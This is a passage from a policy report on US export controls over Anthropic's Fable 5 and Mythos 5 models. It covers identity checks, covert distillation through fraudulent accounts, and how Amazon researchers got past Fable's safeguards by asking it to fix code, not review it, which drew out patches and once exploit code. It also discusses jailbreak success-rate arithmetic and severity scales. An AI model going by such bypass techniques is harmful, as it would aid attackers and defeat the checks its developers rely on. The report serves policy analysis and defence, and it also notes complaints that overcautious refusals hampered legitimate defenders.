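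Even a perfect identity check identifies only the person who takes it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The company itself could have passed any such check.

Providers often have no direct relationship with the user. A company may buy access for its entire staff, and only the company knows who they are. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised employers to map which users had access to the two models and whether any foreign nationals could reach them "directly or indirectly". Cloud platforms also sell access to other companies' models, so the developer may see the platform's traffic without knowing who is behind it. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI warns that it may limit access to its more permissive cybersecurity models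 through such platforms because it knows less about who is using them and why.

Resellers make users harder to identify, and sometimes the user doesn't know which model she is using. Anthropic says Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers. The requests came through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Checking the account holders' identity documents would not have told Anthropic the nationalities of Moonshot's customers.

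### What a 98% effective check would do

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 30 million of which belong to foreign persons. It finds a check that catches 98% of the foreigners and wrongly blocks only 2% of everyone else. (These numbers are invented, and they are generous to the check.)

| | Blocked | Still have access |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million foreign persons | 29.4 million | 600,000 |
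| 70 million others | 1.4 million | 68.6 million |

The check leaves 600,000 covered users with access and shuts out 1.4 million people whom the order doesn't cover. If all 1.4 million appealed and each case took an employee ten minutes, the appeals would take about 233,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work for one person.

The 600,000 are also unlikely to be a random sample of foreigners. A Canadian student will probably give up when the provider asks for a US passport, but a foreign intelligence officer can get help from professionals. The people the government most wants to exclude are therefore probably overrepresented among those who get through.

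The provider would also be legally responsible for them. BIS can impose civil penalties under the EAR without proving that a company intended to break the rules, though criminal penalties require a willful violation. Lawyers dispute whether answering a prompt is an export. If it is, an honest provider with this check would still commit at least 600,000 violations, counting one per account. ECRA sets the maximum civil penalty at $300,000 per violation, before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. At $300,000 each, 600,000 violations come to $180 billion. BIS would not seek anything like that, and it treats a serious compliance program as a reason for leniency, but a company's lawyers can't promise leniency in advance.

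The provider faces these penalties only for foreigners who get through. It may lose a customer by wrongly blocking an American, but that doesn't violate the export rules, so it has a reason to make the check stricter. A check that catches 99.9% of foreigners and wrongly blocks 15% of everyone else would reduce the violations to 30,000 and shut out 10.5 million permitted users. Shutting the model down entirely, as Anthropic did, reduces the violations to zero and shuts out all 70 million.

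### Who owns the customer

A provider can check a company's ownership once and apply the result to thousands of employees. Anthropic voluntarily adopted an ownership test in September 2025. It had already refused customers in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organization subject to control from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its products. This includes organizations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

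Anthropic reasoned that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where its subsidiary operates or what its employees would prefer. It also worried that such companies would use Claude to train competing models.

Other American developers restrict access differently. The Next Web reports that OpenAI and Google sell AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales are legal, although all three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. OpenAI says it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse, and that nationality alone shouldn't decide access. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks Chinese companies shouldn't have access to the most advanced models, wherever they log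 in from.

The US government has been less consistent than Anthropic about majority ownership. The November rule on rented chips depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. But the Bureau of Industry and Security has suspended its Affiliates Rule, which would extend the restrictions on certain blacklisted companies to firms in which they own at least a 50% stake. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the delay to the trade truce with China.

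An ownership test excludes different people than a nationality test does. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a German machine maker with 5,000 employees, Anthropic's rule denies access to all 5,000, nearly all of them German, while a Chinese engineer at an American-owned competitor keeps his access. If the Chinese company then sells a fifth of its stake, it is left with 48%, below the 50% threshold, although Anthropic could still decide that it controls the machine maker.

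To verify a business, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number. These identify the company but not its owners. Whoever checks the ownership has to trace it, possibly through holding companies in several countries, and repeat the search when shares change hands.

Employees can also get around a test that applies only to their employer. According to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), the payments company Ant gave its staff corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reimbursed engineers for using Claude. If an engineer pays with her own card and claims the money back, the provider sees a private customer with no corporate owner to investigate.

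### What the customer wants the model for

Testing for intended use comes closest to what governments worry about, since a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may ask a model the same question. The provider can't observe intentions, but it can screen prompts automatically, look for suspicious patterns over time, or ask customers to explain and document their work before giving them access.

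Screening everyone can produce mostly false alarms because dangerous users are rare. Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million accounts belong to foreign intelligence officers, and a classifier is as accurate as the nationality check above. It would flag 980 of those accounts and about two million innocent ones, so about one in 2,000 flagged accounts would belong to an intelligence officer.

Anthropic found that even careful reading of the prompts may not reveal who is using a model. Its September report described a user who had Claude draft a grant application to study how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Anthropic's classifier, which was not designed to block this kind of research,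 did not block the request. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic concluded that providers can safely offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted-access programs, which vet users first. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* had already described a cybersecurity pilot based on identity and trust. By April OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

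The program is now called Daybreak. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, risk and intended use, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Individuals also need hardware security keys, physical devices that make an account harder to steal or share. OpenAI restricts access to its newest capabilities even further. Before OpenAI launched its Astra model, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities.

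Vetting takes time and drives away some legitimate users. In testimony to the Senate, Toner (2026) described this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use.

Providers also keep records to detect misuse that no single prompt reveals. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* acknowledged that this "carries real costs for us with customers". A law firm or hospital, for example, may have promised its own clients that nobody else would store their information.

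### The distillation campaigns

The best evidence of how well these tests work comes from companies that Anthropic was already trying to exclude. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed a series of campaigns by Chinese AI developers to distill Claude into their own models.

| Disclosed | Developer | Period | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Before February 23 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
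| June | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | About 25,000 | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 5,380 in one network | Over 23 million |
| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Not disclosed | Over 12.1 million |
| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one operation | Over 3.4 million |
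| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic reported the June figures in a letter to US lawmakers. The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding their totals could count some exchanges twice.

Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges averaged about 26 per account per day. A busy programmer could send that many, so a limit on each account's use would not have exposed the campaign. Anthropic instead looked for connections between accounts. In the February cases it found shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at the same skill, and it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers.

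Finding the accounts did not end the campaigns. Alibaba averaged 640,000 exchanges a day in the period covered by the June letter, and about 1.6 million a day from May to July. Either its operators sped up or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to a second. Just Security notes that in the earlier campaigns, new accounts replaced banned ones within hours.

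Anthropic produced all of these counts itself, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. It has also lobbied for stricter export controls. But the US government supports the general account. In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers and accused them of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

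Critics in China object to the word "attack". Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that American companies are presenting a widely accepted technique as theft and a security threat. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate in itself, but objects to companies doing it covertly, without permission and through fraudulent accounts. Such use violates Anthropic's terms of service, but Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that export controls did not cover unauthorized distillation at scale.

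These campaigns suggest that a provider can't reliably exclude a well-funded company from a product that almost anyone else can buy. Anthropic's bans based on location and ownership both applied to Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a large gray market that serves students, professors and hobbyists in China as well as the developers. Its sellers provide accounts, payment services and false identities, and some charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. Uren expects them to adapt to any restriction short of a complete ban. An order against all foreigners would give this market many new customers outside China.

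Providers had more success making particular skills hard to copy. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable's cybersecurity abilities because the safeguards degraded its results. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. Anthropic also says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos, which it offers only to vetted organizations. That is encouraging, but Anthropic may have missed an attempt, and a distiller has fewer accounts to hide among when a model has few customers.

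The three agencies recommend that companies share information about suspicious accounts and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would make the stolen data less useful, but they would also make wrongful suspicions harder to correct, because a customer who gets deliberately worse answers may never find out and so may never appeal, as a wrongly blocked customer can.

Uren thinks penalizing the companies behind the campaigns is more promising than improving checks, since Alibaba has American investors and operations. But the administration held back from blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

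### Privacy and discrimination

Checking the nationality of every account holder would require tens of millions of people to hand over identity documents to use a chatbot. TechRadar reports that some Claude users were already worried about how long the company would store their data and how else it might use it. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images, that it doesn't train models on them, and that it shares them only with its fraud-prevention partners or when the law requires it. The legal exception matters to dissidents who fear a government. People also tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and a leak linking those conversations to their passports would be hard to undo.

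Nationality is also a crude measure of danger. An order like the one in June would exclude a Canadian nurse but not an American fraudster. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that controls on use make private companies gatekeepers who must monitor customers and judge their intentions, although the companies' commercial incentives may not match the public interest.

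The security case is still substantial. Anthropic's September report describes a suspected Russian state espionage group that used Claude at every stage of its operations, from choosing targets to organizing stolen data. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, including government ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. Lutnick's concern about foreign military intelligence was realistic, although this group used Claude models that the June order didn't cover. Identity checks can't stop such a group from borrowing an account, but they make each replacement account slower and more expensive to get.

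Whether that benefit justifies the intrusion depends on how many people have to go through the check and what they get afterward. It is reasonable to ask a few thousand security professionals for identification before giving them a model that can break into networks, but asking 100 million people for proof of citizenship is a far greater burden and mostly excludes foreigners who pose no threat. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes letting anyone use basic models anonymously, with stricter identity checks and record-keeping for more capable models.

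Anthropic's current checks are somewhere in between. The company can demand identification when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it. Its July 2026 privacy policy also allows identity checks on free and paid personal accounts, but according to *Claude Users Face Mandatory ID Verification*, that change did not apply to business customers. Ant's employees had reportedly been using corporate accounts.

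## Which safety flaws justify a control, and when they are fixed

A provider that can't be sure who is using its model has to rely on safeguards that work on everyone. Amazon's researchers got past one of Fable's safeguards in June, and the dispute that followed mixed up three questions: whether Fable did something its safeguards should have stopped, whether its answers gave attackers anything new, and whether Anthropic's later repair worked. The answers can differ. For example, if someone tricks a model into explaining how to pick a cheap padlock, a safeguard has failed, but the person gains little because the same instructions are easy to find online.

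### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest public description is in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* by Katie Moussouris, the security expert whom Anthropic asked to read Amazon's report. She writes that the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and a Claude Opus model open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities, and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked the models to review the code for security problems, and Fable refused. But Fable wrote patches when they asked the models to fix the code instead. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing the patches, which took several manual steps.

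A patch reveals where the flaw was. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that the model had to find the vulnerabilities to repair them, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weak spots. The test scripts could also help an attacker, because one way to check a patch is to try the attack it should prevent. According to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, Moussouris acknowledged that people could develop the scripts into "proof of concept code", which demonstrates that an attack works.

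According to Anthropic's June 30 account, Fable itself wrote exploit code in one case. That is slightly more serious, because an attacker needs less skill if the model does the last step.

### Whether Fable's safeguards failed

Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. People who defend software find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she thinks helping with that work is the most valuable thing a model can do for security. Anthropic officials at first took a similar position, telling the administration that the finding did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable's safety systems, Axios reported. By June 30 the company was calling it a borderline case and had trained a new classifier to block it.

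In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can better restrict access to trustworthy users |
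| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or already identified flaws | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. A classifier can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the company sets it to block some requests that are probably fine. Similarly, a bar that can't legally serve anyone under 21 could refuse everyone who looks younger than 25. If the staff serve a 23-year-old who looks 23, they break the bar's rule but not the law.

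Anthropic uses the margin to separate minor jailbreaks from narrow and universal ones, which unlock dangerous help. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the classifier was meant to block only as a precaution. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this group.

That is convincing for most of what Fable did. Finding known flaws is low-risk under Anthropic's categories, and repairing them is benign. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Code that attacks one known vulnerability is a mild example, but it is still something Anthropic says it blocks. So Fable's safeguards failed at least once, unless the demonstration was only the kind of test script that Moussouris described.

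### What the answers gave attackers

Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models to find out whether Fable's answers added anything. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model than Fable.

If those results are right, an attacker gained almost nothing from the answers Amazon obtained. The security experts who signed the open letter against the order argued the same from their own experience, writing that models of this class were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report, and she had read it at Anthropic's request.

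Officials saw a greater danger because they reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable within days, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. An Axios report quoted in Feedbagel's *Amazon alert leads White House to force takedown of Anthropic's Fable 5* said the researchers had reached parts of Mythos that threaten national security. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* summarizes a Politico report that Amodei's arguments did not persuade officials, who felt that Amazon's findings were proof enough.

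Anthropic compared the answers Amazon got, while officials worried about the answers somebody else could get with the same technique. The researchers sensibly tested Fable on known and planted flaws so that they could check whether it was right. But that test can't show what would happen if an attacker asked Fable to fix an important program full of undiscovered flaws. The technique might then draw on skills that weaker models lack.

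Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Kahn notes that the technique, as Moussouris describes it, did not unlock Mythos's most powerful skill, finding several vulnerabilities and combining them into an attack without human help. Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. A better test would apply the technique to Fable and several weaker models on the same large body of unfamiliar code, and count the serious flaws that only Fable found.

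Others besides Amazon got past Fable's safeguards. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. 0DIN, a security company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, says that eleven techniques already in its catalog worked on Fable within hours of its release. 0DIN has a commercial reason to publicize such results, and a working jailbreak may unlock something unrelated to hacking.

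Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported in July on a Russian-speaking hacker who had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Criminals want jailbreaks, so it is unwise to dismiss a new one before testing it, but that doesn't mean Amazon's technique would have helped them.

### The new classifier

Anthropic's remedy was a classifier trained to recognize the behavior described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable.

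Anthropic says models including Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, so the repair does little to keep those answers from a determined user. It can still help by stopping people from using the technique to reach whatever additional skill Fable has, but only if the technique could do more than Amazon demonstrated, which Anthropic denies.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This is useful support from the department that issued the order, but the public account of it comes from Anthropic, which had to satisfy that department. It also doesn't show how much the new classifier improved the safeguards. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily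 strong, their general quality can't have been the reason for taking Fable offline.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) provides evidence independent of both the company and the government. In July, the research group tested four leading models under identical conditions to estimate how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to provide such help for under $300. The result suggests that Fable's safeguards were among the best available after its return, but the group did not set out to test Amazon's technique specifically.

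The extra protection also restricted legitimate users. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and security workers had already joked about how cautious Fable was at launch. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that days after the model came back, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and refusals to answer basic biology questions.

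In June, Moussouris predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is accurate, the classifier does block the technique. But she was right that the model would become less useful to defenders, because the classifier works by refusing some of the ordinary repair work she wanted to protect. In July she was still objecting to "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

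Anthropic also opened a program for researchers to report further cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls the program unusually transparent because participants don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement and may warn other affected companies. But it doesn't pay participants, and it excludes jailbreaks involving chemical or biological weapons. According to the article, most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programs altogether.

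### What a 99% blocking rate proves

An attacker who keeps trying can get past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
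|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

*Chance of at least one success, if attempts are independent.*

Current models have rates in this range for other dangers. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. At 1.4%, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

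A test in which every attempt fails doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, testers who made 300 attempts would see no successes about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.049. So 300 attempts without a success show only that the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Statisticians approximate this limit by dividing three by the number of attempts, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

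These calculations hold only if attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. If ten of 1,000 ways of wording a request always work and the other 990 never do, the average success rate is 1%. Somebody who picks one wording at random and repeats it 100 times still has only a 1% chance of success, while somebody who tries 100 different wordings has about a 65% chance. Once she finds one that works, she can use it every time and share it with others, until the provider notices.

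Repeated blocked requests look suspicious, so Anthropic may close an account long before its owner has made 100 attempts. Closing accounts helps much less against attackers who have thousands of them, as the distillation campaigns did.

Attackers also invent new methods, and testing a classifier against old ones doesn't show how well it will handle them, so test results can quickly go out of date. CNAS reports that in January 2026 an Anthropic defense went through 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. Dividing three by 198,000 would put the success rate below about one in 66,000, but those attempts used the methods of the time. In February the UK AI Security Institute developed a technique that turns a closed model's refusals into a score, which an attacker can then improve step by step. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, though that is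 OpenAI's model, not Anthropic's.

A leaked answer may still be harmless if it is vague, wrong, or repeats what a free scanner would have found. Many attacks also require several kinds of help. If an attacker needs five separate answers and can try 100 times for each, a 1% success rate per attempt gives her a 63% chance of getting any one answer and about a 10% chance of getting all five. The provider also has up to 500 suspicious requests to notice. A single leak matters far more if one answer is enough to cause serious damage.

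The blocking rate of over 99% is good evidence that Anthropic dealt with the technique in Amazon's report. To show that Anthropic had also dealt with the underlying weakness, independent testers would need to try wordings that Anthropic had not used in training, adapt when they failed, and report how long they took to succeed. They would also need to count the harmless requests that the classifier refused, because a classifier can block every attack by refusing all requests.

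### Scoring a jailbreak

Software companies share a system for rating vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modeled its proposed scale for jailbreaks on CVSS. Anthropic was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version just after Fable's return.

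The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score a jailbreak on four points and add up the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
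- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the grading stops and the jailbreak is a CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which graders may raise, for example because a developer can't fix the problem soon.

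Anthropic illustrates the first point with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious. Today the same finding would score zero, because every scanner can detect it.

Amazon's finding scores very differently depending on whose account is right. Officials have not published a score, so the last column below is based on what they appear to have feared.

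| | On Anthropic's facts | On the government's fears |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models gave the same answers | High, because the technique reaches skills that only Mythos has |
| Breadth | Low, because it worked for one kind of task | High, because it works on almost any code |
| Ease of weaponization | Moderate, because people had to do several steps by hand | High, because Fable wrote exploit code itself |
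| Discoverability | High, because programmers make such requests every day | High, for the same reason |
| Likely level | CJS-0 | CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

The first row matters most because the other three scores don't count if the capability gain really was zero. If the gain was above zero, the simplicity of the technique becomes a reason for alarm, and so does Moussouris's claim that nobody can properly fix it. The scale would not have settled the June dispute, but both sides could have used it to see that they needed to measure the capability gain.

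The choice of comparison is also very important. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body for leading AI developers, says that which baseline to use for measuring added risk is an open question. Under Anthropic's rule, every powerful model that becomes widely available lowers the score of the next jailbreak. If four companies release equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that a leak from its own model adds no risk beyond that of the other three, even though attackers are much better off than before any of the four existed.

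In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak scores higher the more developers and models it affects, and this factor makes up 40% of the score. That suits a company looking for widespread weaknesses, whereas Anthropic's rule suits someone deciding whether to withdraw one product.

The CNAS proposal has four criteria, one of which, depth, has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. Depth measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation, or an agent carrying out a long task. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency grade jailbreaks, reproducing each one and trying it on other companies' models. That would address a weakness of Anthropic's scale, which is that a developer has an incentive to give jailbreaks of its own models a low score.

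In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed an industry scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that also considers a jailbreak's scope and how easy it is to deploy, so it closely resembles Anthropic's draft. The White House had already finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, which *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August. Such tests could help graders with their first step, establishing what a jailbreak might unlock.

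### Whether "no jailbreaks" is an impossible standard

Anthropic's broadest objection to the order rested on the well-supported claim that no developer can prevent every jailbreak. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every leading system tested was vulnerable. But the effort required varied widely. Getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content, and the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months.

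The government never publicly announced a rule against all jailbreaks, which would be impossible to meet. It said it wanted Anthropic to fix one reported jailbreak, and the company did so in about two weeks, so a duty to repair serious flaws within a reasonable time is workable. Anthropic's better complaint was that the government had published no test for which flaws were serious, since a developer can't comply with a standard that it learns about only by phone.

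A tougher reply to Anthropic is that if every safeguard eventually fails, a developer should decide whether to release a model by considering what would happen after its safeguards fail. Some abilities may then be too dangerous to offer to the public, whatever classifier is used. Anthropic accepts this reasoning for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5. It argued that several layers of protection, with monitoring to catch successful attacks, reduced Fable 5's risks to roughly those of models already on the market.

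This reply is most persuasive when a single success could cause an irreversible catastrophe, as with instructions for a biological weapon. It is weaker for finding software flaws, because defenders can use the same answers to repair their systems, and one leaked flaw usually affects only some systems. A model that could plan and carry out whole attacks on banks or power grids would be closer to the biological case.

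Withholding a model protects people only while attackers can't get the same abilities elsewhere. FAR.AI subtitled its July results "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model", since an attacker whom Fable refuses can turn to a competing model with weaker safeguards. Removing Fable mostly inconveniences defenders if that model has the same abilities, but otherwise gives them time to prepare.

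The government also has options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. CNAS recommends matching the response to the risk, starting with a patch for the specific jailbreak, then broader changes to the safeguards, then limiting access to verified users, and finally cutting off the public. For Amazon's finding, the published evidence supports a patch. Verified access would suit the exploit writing and break-in work that Anthropic already classes as high-risk. Security professionals need these uses, but Anthropic says it will keep blocking them in Fable until it can better tell who is asking.

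## The terms on which access was restored

In June the Commerce Department started with controls at the severe end of the range that CNAS describes, then relaxed them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved organizations regain access to Mythos 5 on June 26 and withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. He made each change by letter and tied it to promises by Anthropic.

### The June 26 letter

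Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, who had been negotiating with him in person. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Amodei, to whom Lutnick had addressed the original order, took a hands-off role that reduced friction. Lutnick found "appropriate safeguards" for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and named those partners in an annex. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026) puts their number at more than 100 American institutions. About 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier that month, so many of them were still waiting.

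Lutnick also removed the license requirement for foreign employees of the listed organizations and of Anthropic. An Indian security engineer at a listed bank, for example, could now use Mythos without a license, but Anthropic would still have needed one to give her access if she worked at an unlisted bank. By approving employers instead of individuals, Lutnick avoided the nationality check that had made the original order unworkable.

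He could easily reimpose the controls. Axios quotes him as reserving the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, but didn't explain what that meant. Wingrove and Metz could not determine which steps had satisfied him.

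### The June 30 letter

Four days later Lutnick told Brown that a license was "no longer required" for either model, as Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He relied on BIS's updated evaluation of the diversion risk and on three undertakings by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists:

- to proactively detect and address security risks
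- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future model releases
- to inform the government of malicious activity

Baran gives much the same list.

On June 26, the promise about releases covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It now also covered models that Anthropic had not yet built. The government gave up its control over two models and gained an undefined role in how Anthropic releases all later ones.

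These promises have an odd legal status. ECRA lets BIS attach conditions to a license, but Lutnick removed the license requirement instead of granting a license. The only consequence he stated was that Commerce might reimpose the requirement, "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". If the original order was lawful, the department could have sent another one anyway, so this clause gave it little new power. But the clause does leave Anthropic guessing what would count as a failure.

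### Anthropic's published commitments

On the same day, Anthropic published four commitments: early government access to new models, rapid sharing of information about safeguards, resources for joint research, and work toward a common industry standard. These partly overlap with the undertakings in the letter.

| Undertaking in the letter | Nearest published commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
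| Detect and address security risks | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and share new safeguards for independent testing | Which jailbreaks are significant, and how quickly |
| Work on protocols and standards for releases | Give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, and help write a voluntary industry standard | How early, and what happens if the government objects |
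| Report malicious activity | Notify officials of significant misuse patterns and share threat reports before publication | How soon after discovery |
| None | Set up research teams and provide computing power for government testing | How much |

Anthropic describes the list as a mix of work it was already doing and new proposals, so the company gave up less than the list's length suggests. Its firmest promise, made elsewhere in the post, is to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks.

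Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms behind the letter have not been disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether Lutnick was relying on the published commitments. If Anthropic halved the computing power it gives to government researchers, it might be breaking a public commitment, but Commerce would have a weak case for calling this a breach because joint research is not among the three undertakings.

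### What the conditions were for

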